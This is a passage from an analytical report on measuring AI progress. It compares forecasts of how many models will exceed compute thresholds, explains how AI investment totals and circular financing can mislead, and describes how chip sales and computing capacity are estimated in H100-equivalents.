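A rough calculation shows why this number is steady. Let T be the total training compute in a year, s the largest model's share of it, and a the average size of the models in the top band as a fraction of the largest. The top band receives 0.9T, and its average model uses a × s × T, so the number of models in it is

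0.9T / (a × s × T) = 0.9 / (a × s)

The total, T, cancels out, so however fast computing power grows, the number of models near the frontier changes only if the largest model's share or the spread of sizes changes. Kumar and Manning assume a middle value of about 0.16 for s. If model sizes are spread evenly over the band on a logarithmic scale, a is about 0.39. The formula then gives about 14 models a year, close to their forecast.

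A fixed threshold captures more new models each year because the largest models rise further above it. The next band down receives a tenth as much compute, but its models are a tenth of the size, so it also contains about 14 models. If compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, the largest model moves up 0.61 of a band (log₁₀ 4.1) annually. The number of new models above the threshold should therefore rise by about 9 (0.61 × 14) each year. Kumar and Manning's medians for 10²⁵ FLOP imply 22 new models in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028, increases of 8 to 10 a year.

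The running total grows by 96% in 2025 but by only 41% in 2028, although Kumar and Manning describe this growth as accelerating. If the 2025 growth rate continued, there would be about 340 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, twice the median forecast.

A relative threshold would keep the number of models steadier, but it needs a stable definition. Epoch AI, for example, now calls a model "frontier" if it was among the top 10 by training compute when released, but in April 2025 it used the top 5. A regulator could instead use distance from the largest model, as Kumar and Manning suggest, and reset the threshold every three months. Whether that would be better than a fixed threshold depends partly on whether a model's risks come from its absolute compute or from how close it is to the frontier.

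The regulator would also need to know how much compute was used to train the largest model. In September 2026, a summary by Epoch AI listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The following month, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cited a *New York Times* figure of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would have been about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the first figure and almost 10²⁶ by the second.

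### A forecast from the largest training run

Epoch AI published its own forecast in May 2025. It first projected the largest training run of each year from trends in hardware spending, which was roughly tripling annually, computing power per dollar, which was growing by a factor of about 1.3 a year, and the length of training runs. Together, these trends implied that the largest run would grow by a factor of about 4.6 a year.

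Epoch then took the distribution of notable models' sizes since 2010, measured relative to the largest run, and adjusted it so that a chosen number of models would fall within a factor of ten of the largest. It projected how many notable models developers would release each year, drew that many from the distribution, and counted those above each threshold.

The median scenario mostly extends past trends. In 2030, the largest cluster of chips costs $200 billion and developers release 162 notable models, 11 of them near the frontier. In the conservative scenario, spending levels off at $30 billion and only three models a year are near the frontier. In the aggressive scenario, the largest cluster costs $1 trillion and more than 50 models are near the frontier. Epoch first assumed higher spending in the median and aggressive scenarios, but reduced it after finding that training all the models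 would take an implausible amount of electricity.

The yearly number of notable models with known training compute had fallen slightly since 2021, and the scenarios also differ in how they account for this apparent decline. The aggressive scenario assumes that it is entirely due to reporting lag and projects 25% annual growth, the rate from 2010 to 2021. The median scenario uses 18%, the average since 2010. In the conservative scenario, the yearly number rises by only three or four each year.

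| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by | Kumar and Manning: median (90% range) | Epoch AI: median (range of scenarios) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 7 (3–11) | about 10 |
| End of 2026 | 24 (12–38) | about 30 (10–80) |
| End of 2027 | 47 (27–81) | about 80 |
| End of 2028 | 81 (45–148) | – |
| End of 2029 | – | 235 (61–528) |

Epoch expects the count to reach about 80 models one year earlier than Kumar and Manning do. Both forecasts are based on Epoch's list of notable models, so any bias in the list affects both.

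Epoch's test of its method was stricter than Kumar and Manning's because it used only data from before the period it predicted. Using data up to 2022, the method predicted how many new models would pass each of four thresholds in 2024, with an average error of five models. With data up to 2019, the average error was 8.5 models. But the test extended the past trend in training compute directly, so it did not check Epoch's assumptions about spending.

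The assumption that most affects the forecast changes over time. At first, the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP depends mainly on how many developers train models close to the frontier. Epoch expects 10²⁶ FLOP to be average for a notable model by 2030, so the count then depends more on the total number of models and how training compute is distributed among them. The shape of that distribution has varied so much between years that choosing a different year to model it on can change the predicted count by up to a factor of two.

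### How the forecasts have done so far

The forecast for the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold looks accurate. Kumar and Manning predicted 32 to 64 models by the end of 2025, with a median of 45, and Epoch AI had already found 33 by June. Epoch AI also reported that developers announced about two such models a month during 2024. At that pace, the total would have reached 45 by December 2025.

The number of known models above 10²⁶ FLOP is at the bottom of the forecast range. There were three by the end of 2025 (Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4), while the median forecasts were 7 and about 10. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment wrote that outside analysts put only a few models above the threshold. Other models may have passed it without outsiders being able to tell, but Epoch's median was probably too high.

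The forecasts for the end of 2026 can soon be checked, but no full count has been published yet. In May, Sexton (2026) wrote in *What Are Frontier AI Models?* that only a handful of models were believed to be above 10²⁶ FLOP, but cited two Epoch publications from 2025 for this.

The compute used for the largest known model gives a rough estimate of how many models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2026. If GPT-6 Astra used nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, the models within a factor of ten of it are roughly those above 10²⁶. Kumar and Manning expected 15 new models that close to the frontier in 2026, and Epoch's median scenario implies about 7. Adding the three from 2025 gives a total of between 10 and 18. That is near the low end of both forecast ranges and well below their medians of 24 and 30. The estimate uses the forecasters' assumptions about how many models are near the frontier, so it is not an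 independent test of their forecasts.

The largest training runs seem to have grown more slowly than Epoch expected. If the largest run had grown by a factor of 4.6 a year after Grok-3 came out in February 2025, it would have reached about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by October 2026, six times the figure for GPT-6 Astra. The comparison exaggerates the shortfall, because Grok-3 was unusually large for its time, and a company may have trained a larger model without disclosing it.

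Even an accurate count of models would differ from the number the law covers. Kumar and Manning point out that European rules would not apply to a model available only in China, and might not apply to video generators. Companies that modify someone else's model could increase that number. In California, most of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and one such developer may have several models above the threshold.

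Some observers worry that companies will keep their models just below 10²⁶ FLOP to avoid California's rules, according to the think tank Brookings. Epoch's forecast does not account for this. If it happened, the count would grow more slowly than forecast even if AI were advancing as fast as before.

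## Adding up investment and partnerships

Forecasts of how many models will pass a compute threshold depend partly on how much companies will spend on computing. But people use "AI investment" for at least five kinds of money, and each of the usual totals covers only some of them.

The most widely quoted totals come from Stanford HAI, which takes them from the database company Quid. Corporate investment in AI reached $581.7 billion in 2025, up 130% from 2024. This total combines private investment ($344.7 billion), mergers and acquisitions ($214.4 billion), and about $23 billion in minority stakes and shares sold on stock markets. The private investment figure covers only companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013.

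None of this includes what large companies spend on their own data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year.

| Kind of money | What it covers | Where the figures come from | Recent figure |
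|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment | Money put into privately held AI companies | Deal databases | $344.7 billion in 2025 |
| Mergers and acquisitions | Prices paid for AI companies | Deal databases | $214.4 billion in 2025 |
| Capital expenditure | Chips, servers and buildings | Company accounts | $720–740 billion forecast for four companies in 2026 |
| Public research money | Government grants and programmes | National budgets, OECD | – |
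| Promised spending | Contracts and announced projects | Company accounts, press releases | $924 billion in purchase commitments by Google's parent company, Alphabet |

Adding the rows together would count some money twice. The corporate total already does this, because if a laboratory raises $1 billion and uses it to buy a start-up, the total rises by $2 billion. Acquisitions also mostly change who owns a company, not how much it can spend on research. Private investment and capital expenditure are therefore better evidence of the pace of AI development than the corporate total.

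### What capital expenditure includes

Most of this capital expenditure pays for computing, but some goes elsewhere. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, of which its cloud division, AWS, spent $51.1 billion. Much of the rest presumably went on warehouses and deliveries. Google spent the vast majority of its $51.4 billion on technical infrastructure. About 65% of that went on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centres. The servers generally last six years and the data centres 7 to 40, so money spent on construction adds less computing straight away than the same sum spent on servers.

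The accounts also leave out some computing that a company will use but not buy. Meta owns 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion. Its partners will pay the remaining $33 billion or so, and Meta will lease the sites from 2028 and 2029. Fitzgerald was unsure whether even Meta's 20% would appear in its reported capital expenditure. Delays can also lower the figures. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

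Quarterly accounts are a useful check on annual claims. Stanford HAI states that Google's capital expenditure exceeded $150 billion in 2025. Google's spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 114% higher than a year earlier, which implies about $24 billion for the third quarter of 2025. Four quarters at that level would total $96 billion, so Stanford HAI's figure is probably wrong.

The companies have also begun to describe their plans for 2027, using phrases such as "accelerate" and "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. That would be about 37% more than in 2026, a growth rate less than half that of the latest quarter.

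### Funding rounds in 2026

Venture capital, or investment in young companies in exchange for shares, has also reached a record. *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026), from the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, puts the world total for all industries at $698.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. The number of deals fell by 23% (Dominguez, 2026, *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*), so the average deal was about 2.6 times as large. AI companies received 82.7% of the $515.8 billion invested in the United States, or about $427 billion. Stanford HAI counted $285.9 billion of private AI investment there in all of 2025, but the two figures probably use different definitions, so the difference between them is not a reliable measure of growth.

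Totals differ between databases even for a single quarter. For the third quarter of 2025, KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q3 2025* (2025) gives a world total of $120.7 billion, while SiliconANGLE (2025) reported $97 billion, based on Crunchbase data. A fifth of the gap comes from xAI's funding round, which KPMG put at $10 billion and Crunchbase at $5.3 billion. The two figures for xAI may differ because a round can combine shares with loans, and some databases may leave out the loans.

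Totals for generative AI investment are further apart. Struta (2025), of S&P Global Market Intelligence, counted $73.6 billion in the first three quarters of 2025, while Stanford HAI counted $170.9 billion for the full year. The two almost certainly used different definitions, because otherwise the fourth quarter would have needed to bring in $97 billion, about five times as much as the third, for both totals to be right.

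KPMG's first published figure for venture capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 was $170.9 billion, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026). That is 42% above KPMG's first figure for the same quarter of 2025.

### A few giant rounds

Four companies raised about $188 billion in the first quarter of 2026: OpenAI ($122 billion), Anthropic ($30 billion), xAI ($20 billion) and the robotaxi company Waymo ($16 billion). This was about 65% of the world's venture capital, according to CryptoRank's *These 3 Charts Show How Venture Capital Has Concentrated At The Top* (2026). That share implies a total of about $289 billion, of which $101 billion went to other companies. In Crunchbase's figures for the third quarter of 2025, the three largest AI rounds totaled $20.3 billion and all other rounds about $77 billion. Total funding therefore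 tripled in half a year, while funding outside the largest rounds grew by about a third.

A series that depends so heavily on a few rounds can fall as abruptly as it rose. *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (Riley, 2026) gives a half-year total that leaves about $221 billion for the second quarter once the first quarter is subtracted. KPMG's figure for the third quarter is lower still. The sources differ, and deals recorded late may raise the latest figure, but venture funding seems to have fallen in both the second and third quarters, even though the nine-month total doubled.

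Growth in 2025 was broader. In Stanford HAI's table of deals, the number of private AI investments of known size rose 56%, from 3,329 to 5,181, and their average size rose 46%, to $66.5 million. The number of deals under $50 million rose by about half, and the number over $1 billion rose from 15 to 28. Capital was still concentrated in large deals. PitchBook's *AI Megadeals and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025) attributes 38.9% of all capital invested to the ten largest venture deals. An analyst can test how much a reported rise depends on a few companies by recalculating it without the ten largest deals in each period.

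A large laboratory can also drop out of the private investment total by listing on a stock market. Money it raises afterwards no longer counts as private investment, so the total could fall while AI companies were raising more money than ever.

### Following $10 billion in a circle

Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of new shares in a laboratory. The laboratory uses the money to rent computing from a cloud company, which buys the chips from the same chip maker. To keep the numbers simple, assume the cloud company charges only what it paid for the chips.

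1. When the laboratory sells its shares, private investment rises by $10 billion. Corporate investment, which includes private investment, rises by the same amount.
2. When it signs the rental contract, promised spending rises by $10 billion.
3. When the cloud company buys the chips, its capital expenditure rises by $10 billion.
4. The chip maker reports $10 billion in revenue, which investors may take as evidence of growing demand for AI.

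Each figure is correct, but an analyst who added private investment, promised spending and capital expenditure would get $30 billion, when the only new equipment was $10 billion worth of chips. If the laboratory bought the chips directly, there would be no rental contract and the total for the four big cloud companies would not change.

The chip maker has its $10 billion back. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, it has in effect paid $3 billion for shares valued at $10 billion. The laboratory can train models on the chips, so the computing capacity is real. But the sales are weaker evidence of demand because the chip maker funded them itself.

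The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition and consumer regulator, found similar arrangements between cloud companies and laboratories. It studied three partnerships, using a legal power to demand internal documents. Its staff's findings are in the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), which also collects the publicly reported sums:

| Partnership | Investment | Laboratory's commitment to spend on the investor's cloud |
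|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Anthropic committed to spend more with Google than Google had invested in it. Amazon's figure excludes any commitment that came with the second $4 billion of its investment. The FTC's staff call such commitments "circular spending" and consider them a way for cloud companies to limit their possible losses. Internal documents suggested that several companies saw their investments and cloud contracts as linked, although one cloud company had said publicly that separate teams handled the two. In the documents, one company listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for a partnership, and another noted that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

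The sums are now much larger. The Bank of England expects the large cloud companies to issue over $305 billion in bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as the year before, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). In the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, its Financial Policy Committee warned that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which the committee believes makes stress in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others. Much of the financing runs through special-purpose vehicles, separate companies that hold a project and its debts, while the cloud companies support them with leases and guarantees.

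The Bank of England estimates the four cloud companies' debts and other commitments at slightly more than $4 trillion. According to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026), the other commitments include leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities. The total is a stock of possible liabilities, over five times the companies' capital expenditure for 2026, and they may never have to pay out on some of the guarantees. Quoting it as spending on AI would greatly exaggerate the pace of investment.

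Circular financing also makes the investment series less independent. If one large laboratory could not raise its next round, private investment would fall, its cloud supplier might cancel orders, and chip sales would drop. An analyst who sees all three rise together should treat them as one piece of evidence rather than three.

### Labels and promises

*AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that AI took almost two-thirds of the world's venture capital in the third quarter of 2026, which gives start-ups good reason to call themselves AI companies. The label covers very different businesses, and PitchBook warns that AI "should not be seen as a single sector". Quid's total for 2025 includes $31.6 billion for data management and $14.6 billion for internet-connected devices, where AI may be a small part of the product. The category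 closest to the development of AI itself (infrastructure, models, research and governance) received $143.2 billion, or 42% of the total.

Relabelling cannot explain most of the recent growth in AI investment. Total venture capital doubled, whereas it would have stayed level if investors had only relabelled the same funds. Relabelling could explain more of the 71% rise in the number of newly funded AI companies in 2025, because a small software firm adds as much to that count as OpenAI does.

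Promised sums are the least reliable of the five kinds. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX announced Stargate, a plan to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion in US data centres by 2029. That September, OpenAI signed a five-year contract with Oracle for $300 billion of computing, starting in 2027. The contract is part of Stargate, so adding the two would count some of the same data centres twice. The contract also averages $60 billion a year, far more than the roughly $16 billion OpenAI spent on computing in 2025.

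Alphabet's $924 billion is firmer because it comes from signed agreements. But those agreements cover several years, and the total is more than four times the company's expected capital expenditure for 2026. The simplest way to avoid these errors is to count money in the year a company pays it and keep commitments in a separate series.

### State funds in China

Private investment in AI in 2025 was 23 times as high in the United States as in China, at $285.9 billion against $12.4 billion. The comparison leaves out China's government guidance funds, which the state sets up to earn a return while supporting its priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds invested $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion in AI companies. By comparison, private investors put $131.8 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2013 and 2025.

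The $184 billion covers 24 years, so adding it directly to a figure for one year would be misleading. Spread evenly, it comes to under $8 billion a year. Adding that to China's private investment in 2025 would reduce the ratio of US to Chinese investment from 23 to about 14. If the funds had invested all of the money in their last ten years and continued at the same rate, the ratio would be about nine. On these assumptions, including the missing state money would narrow the gap substantially but not close it.

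The private investment figures also leave out AI spending by Alibaba, one of the leading model developers, because it is a listed company. In March 2025 China also announced a $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies, but like Stargate, that is a promise. A fair comparison would add public money and capital expenditure on both sides.

### Rising prices

Spending can grow because companies are buying more or because they are paying higher prices. When many of them compete for the same chips, electricity and building workers, prices tend to rise. If capital expenditure grew by 84% while the prices of comparable equipment and construction rose by 20%, the companies would be getting only 53% more equipment and construction (1.84 / 1.20 = 1.53). General inflation figures correct for this poorly, because AI companies buy an unusual mix of goods. Better chips have the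 opposite effect, since they provide more computing per dollar, so an analyst who wants to know how much computing the money bought should count the chips.

### Does investment lead progress or follow it?

AI can advance quickly while investment falls, so an official who judges the pace by investment can wrongly conclude that it is slowing. In Stanford HAI's series, corporate investment in AI fell from $361 billion in 2021 to $253 billion in 2022 and $201 billion in 2023. AI became far more capable over the same period, with OpenAI releasing ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March.

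Investors seem to have reacted to these models instead. Corporate investment rose 189% between 2023 and 2025, and FTC staff date the first wave of billion-dollar partnerships to 2023. The high total for 2021 probably had more to do with a boom in start-ups of every kind. Because of that peak, growth depends heavily on the starting year, and investment in 2025 was only 61% higher than in 2021.

Money also makes later progress possible. One cloud company told the FTC that the quality of AI was "mostly constrained by the amount of AI training computing resources". Laboratories need money before they can rent those resources, and large data centres take years to build. Meta's agreements to start leasing sites in 2028 and 2029 therefore give some indication of computing capacity in those years.

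Most plausibly, better models attract money, which pays for the computing used to train the next ones. Thirteen yearly totals are too few to measure the delays between these steps reliably. Private investment reflects how investors judge recent results, so it is a poor early warning. Capital expenditure is more useful for looking ahead because it comes before new capacity and companies publish forecasts of it. Those forecasts can be too low. In 2026, the four companies' combined forecast rose from about $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion in October.

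The loop could also break for financial reasons. Over the year to September 2026, the four companies had $62 billion left after paying for their operations and capital expenditure, 70% less than the year before. The more they depend on borrowing, the more investment could fall for reasons unrelated to AI research, such as a rise in interest rates.

### What counts as a partnership

A partnership can be any lasting agreement between organisations that develop, supply or use AI. Counts usually draw on four types:

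- **Licences** let one company use another's technology. In July 2025 Google agreed to pay $2.4 billion for a licence from Windsurf, a start-up that made AI coding tools, and hired its key staff. The deal resembled an acquisition, but a count of acquisitions could miss it.
- **Cloud deals** commit a laboratory to rent computing, as in OpenAI's contract with Oracle.
- **Equity stakes** give one company part of another. Amazon and Google reportedly hold shares in Anthropic that carry no votes.
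- **Joint research** leaves the clearest public record, in papers and models that companies and universities produce together.

One agreement can belong to several types. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI included an investment, an exclusive cloud contract and rights to OpenAI's technology. A database that counts agreements might list it once, while one that counts contracts might list it three or more times, adding an entry at each renewal.

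In the best-known count, published in April 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) identified an "interconnected web" of over 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says such arrangements often include investment and shared data or computing, and sometimes exclusive rights to distribute a model. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *CMA Publishes Update on Its Initial Review into AI Foundation Models*, the CMA was considering whether partnerships could strengthen the position of companies that already dominate parts of the market.

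The FTC examined only three partnerships but learned much more about each. Its staff found that the cloud companies gained shares or rights to revenue, some influence over decisions, and confidential information about the laboratories' models and finances. The laboratories got discounted computing and technical support. In at least one partnership, employees of one company worked inside the other, and one company described these employees as the main way of passing on technical knowledge. The staff did not assess whether any of this was illegal. According to *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Troutman, the significance of the findings is uncertain because the study took place under the previous US administration.

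### Spread or concentration

The FTC's evidence supports reading a rise in partnerships as either the spread of AI or its concentration in fewer hands. Partnerships can spread AI because a laboratory without its own data centres gets the computing to train a leading model, which the cloud company's customers can then use. But a partnership can also replace a possible competitor. Executives at one cloud company agreed that it made no sense to spend twice on generative AI when they had already invested in a laboratory. Another company saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models were good enough, which would eventually add a competitor. Exclusive contracts and the cost of moving to another cloud can also tie a laboratory to its investor.

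Suppose the number of agreements rises from 30 to 90. If each of the 60 new agreements links two organisations that have no other agreements, 120 organisations have joined the network. If six large companies instead each sign one agreement with each of the same ten laboratories, the number still rises by 60, but at most 16 organisations have joined.

An analyst can distinguish the two by also counting the different organisations involved and the share of agreements that include the best-connected companies. The CMA's total cannot provide that share because it covers only agreements with the six companies. A single total from 2024 also cannot show whether partnerships are becoming more common. Any later count should also record which agreements have ended, because a running total of announcements does not fall when they end.

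## Measuring chips and computing capacity

Spending depends on prices as well as quantities, so analysts also measure the hardware itself. They track how good new chips are, how many their makers sell in a given period, and how much computing capacity exists at a given date. Sales (a flow) and capacity (a stock) can grow at quite different rates.

### How good new chips are

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations it could perform each second if it never had to wait for data. Companies that build data centres also care about speed per watt and speed per dollar, because their electricity and money are limited. The table compares four Nvidia chips and one Google chip, using specifications and typical prices from Epoch AI. Speeds are relative to Nvidia's H100.

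| Chip | First sold | Peak speed | Power (watts) | Price | Speed per watt | Speed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 0.32 | 400 | $12,000 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| H100 | 2022 | 1 | 700 | $25,000 | 1 | 1 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2.53 | 1,200 | $37,000 | 1.47 | 1.71 |
| B300 | 2025 | 2.53 | 1,400 | $43,000 | 1.26 | 1.47 |
| Google TPU v6e | 2024 | 0.93 | 380 | $4,100 | 1.71 | 5.7 |

The B200 is eight times as fast as the A100, but it draws three times as much power and costs about three times as much. Speed per watt therefore rose by a factor of 2.7 and speed per dollar by 2.6 in roughly four and a half years, or about 24% a year each. Quoting only peak speed overstates how fast the technology is improving. Stanford HAI finds that leading chips do about ten times as much computation per watt as those of a decade ago, so efficiency has doubled about every three years.

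Speed per dollar also depends on profit margins. Google's chip looks almost six times as good as the H100 because its price is what Google pays Broadcom, the company that has the chips made, while Nvidia's prices include a much larger profit. According to Epoch AI, a B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, a fraction of its selling price. The average speed per dollar of all chips sold can therefore rise simply because Google's chips make up more of the total or because a seller cuts its prices. Epoch's estimate of the average H100 price fell from about $31,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, so a dollar bought about 20% more computing from the same chip.

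### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

A simple count of chips would treat an A100 and a B200 as equal, though the B200 is much faster. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second, and their combined computing power doubled. Computing power grew more than the count because the average chip was faster.

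Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind most published totals, solves this by converting every chip into H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak speed / the H100's peak speed)

Google's TPU v7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPU v7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch compares chips by their speed on 8-bit calculations because it believes the major laboratories now widely use these to both train and run models.

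Chips can usually perform twice as many operations when each number takes up half as many bits, so a chart that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit speeds would show a doubling without any new hardware. Using 8-bit speeds throughout avoids this but misses gains from even smaller formats. According to Epoch AI, new formats have taken three to four years to come into wide use, so counting those gains immediately would be premature. Some 8-bit speeds are guesses. For example, Huawei has not published one for its Ascend 910C, so Epoch assumes it is about double the 16-bit speed.

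H100-equivalents also ignore memory. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, yet Epoch counts them as the same chip because their speeds are similar. A chip with too little memory, or slow links to other chips, spends much of its time waiting for data. In November 2026 Epoch introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity, the usual measure, grew by a factor of 2.6, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

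H100-equivalents also don't reflect utilisation, the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. If one company's chips run at 40% of their peak and another's at 25%, the first gets 1.6 times as much work from the same number of H100-equivalents. This makes comparisons with China especially uncertain. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips when they can get them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses H100-equivalents for its estimates, but warns that a count of operations is not enough on its own. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a system's theoretical performance may not match its usefulness for large-scale training.

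### Estimating sales from company accounts

Most chip makers do not disclose how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI works backwards from their revenue. For Nvidia, the largest, it uses four steps:

1. It takes the revenue that Nvidia reports from computing products for data centres, and removes the 1–5% that it attributes to software and cloud services.
2. It divides the rest among chip types, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors about each one.
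3. It divides the revenue from each type by an estimated average price, which gives a number of chips.
4. It converts the chips into H100-equivalents.

For the first quarter of 2025, Epoch's data include B200 chips worth about $19.3 billion. At $37,000 each, that is about 521,000 chips, or 1.32 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.12 million to 1.54 million. Much of the uncertainty comes from the price, which Epoch thinks could be between $33,000 and $42,000.

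The method can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who disclosed how many chips the company had shipped outside China by October 2025. Huang gave 4 million for the generation that includes the H100, and Epoch's model estimates 4.3 million. For the next generation, Blackwell, he gave 3 million and the model estimates 2.54 million, about 15% lower. Nvidia's slide showed 6 million Blackwells because each one contains two pieces of silicon and Nvidia counted them separately, so an analyst who used the slide's figure would have doubled the Blackwell total.

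Estimates for the other companies are weaker. For Google, Epoch has to estimate how much of Broadcom's revenue comes from Google and what Google pays for each chip. Outside estimates of the TPU v7's price range from $8,000 to $13,000, and the lower price would imply over 60% more chips than the higher one for the same revenue. For Amazon, Epoch first estimated that the company had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, but adopted Amazon's own figure of 1.4 million once the company disclosed it. For Huawei, Epoch relies on other analysts, whose estimates of 910C production in 2025 range from about 300,000 to 653,000.

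In most of Epoch's intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. The estimates count chips once they are ready for installation, so some are not yet running, and do not subtract retired chips. They also leave out smaller makers, which Epoch believes account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. If these omissions stay roughly proportional to the total, they affect its level more than its growth.

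### The incomplete quarter at the end of 2025

The 2026 edition of the AI Index has a chart, based on Epoch's data, that shows total capacity rising from 6.88 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 17.07 million at the end of 2025, a factor of 2.5. From the third quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, capacity rose from 4.98 million to 16.54 million, a factor of 3.3.

These two periods share nine months, so the difference comes from the quarters at either end. The chart shows an increase of 3.90 million in the third quarter of 2025 and only 0.53 million in the fourth. In its underlying data, Epoch AI marks the Nvidia and Google entries for that quarter as incomplete and has no entry for AMD.

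| Company | Total after third quarter of 2025 (millions) | Total after fourth quarter (millions) | Fourth-quarter sales included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 10.66 | 11.38 | To 26 October |
| Google | 2.80 | 3.10 | To 2 November |
| Amazon | 1.49 | 1.88 | Full quarter |
| AMD | 1.02 | Missing | None |
| Huawei | 0.58 | 0.71 | Full quarter |
| All five | 16.54 | 17.07 | – |

The last bar of the chart therefore omits both AMD's latest sales and all 1.02 million H100-equivalents that AMD had already sold.

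If Nvidia and Google kept selling at the same daily rate until the end of December, and AMD sold as much as in the previous quarter, their roughly corrected sales for the quarter were about 2.56 million, 0.85 million and 0.20 million respectively. Adding Amazon's 0.39 million and Huawei's 0.13 million brings the quarter's total to 4.13 million and capacity at the end of the year to about 20.7 million, 3.0 times the figure for the end of 2024.

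Epoch AI's later figures are consistent with this. They put the total at about 20 million, and a lower estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 accounts for most of the difference. The factor of 2.5 therefore results from missing data, while the factor of 3.3 is a fair measure of growth to September 2025 but too high for the calendar year.

### Why sales and total capacity grow at different rates

Stanford HAI's AI Index also reports that global capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, but this figure is the growth rate of sales, not of total capacity. Epoch AI got it by fitting a trend to the computing power sold each quarter, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The figure matches the third-quarter comparison only by coincidence.

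Elsewhere in the same chapter, the AI Index presents a running total as an annual figure. It says 84 notable models were trained on A100 chips "in 2025", but 84 is the total for all years. The same chart shows 69 models for an older Nvidia chip, and the two counts add up to more than the 95 notable models in 2025.

If sales grow at a constant rate for long enough, total capacity grows at that rate too. When the growth rate of sales changes, the growth rate of capacity takes years to match it. In the example below, sales and capacity both grew sixfold each year up to year 1, after which sales grew by a factor of 2.5.

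| Year | Sales | Growth in sales | Total capacity | Growth in capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | × 6 | 7.2 | × 6 |
| 2 | 15 | × 2.5 | 22.2 | × 3.1 |
| 3 | 37.5 | × 2.5 | 59.7 | × 2.7 |
| 4 | 93.8 | × 2.5 | 153.5 | × 2.6 |

Growth in capacity slowed three years in a row, although growth in sales slowed only once. An official who saw only total capacity might think the industry was still slowing in year 4.

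The real figures follow a similar pattern. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, new capacity in 2025 was 2.7 times that of 2024, while total capacity tripled. More recently the total grew 2.6-fold in a year, which is closer to the growth in sales, as expected from the example.

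Computing capacity is therefore growing very fast but has not been accelerating. On the logarithmic scale, the growth rate of sales has roughly halved, from 1.79 to 0.92 a year. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch found that this slowdown was not statistically significant. Buyers may also have been waiting for Rubin, the next generation of Nvidia chips, which had not yet contributed to Nvidia's revenue in the quarter ending in July 2026.

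Adding companies to the data exaggerates some of the earlier growth. Epoch's data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin in the first quarter of 2024, so their sales appear all at once. Epoch states that these companies made up less than 10% of production then and that the effect on growth is probably minimal, but in its own table they account for 25% of the computing power sold that quarter. Between the last quarter of 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, sales grew by a factor of 3.1 a year for all five companies and 2.8 for Nvidia and Google alone. Epoch's latest trend avoids the problem because it starts in 2024.

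### Counting data centres

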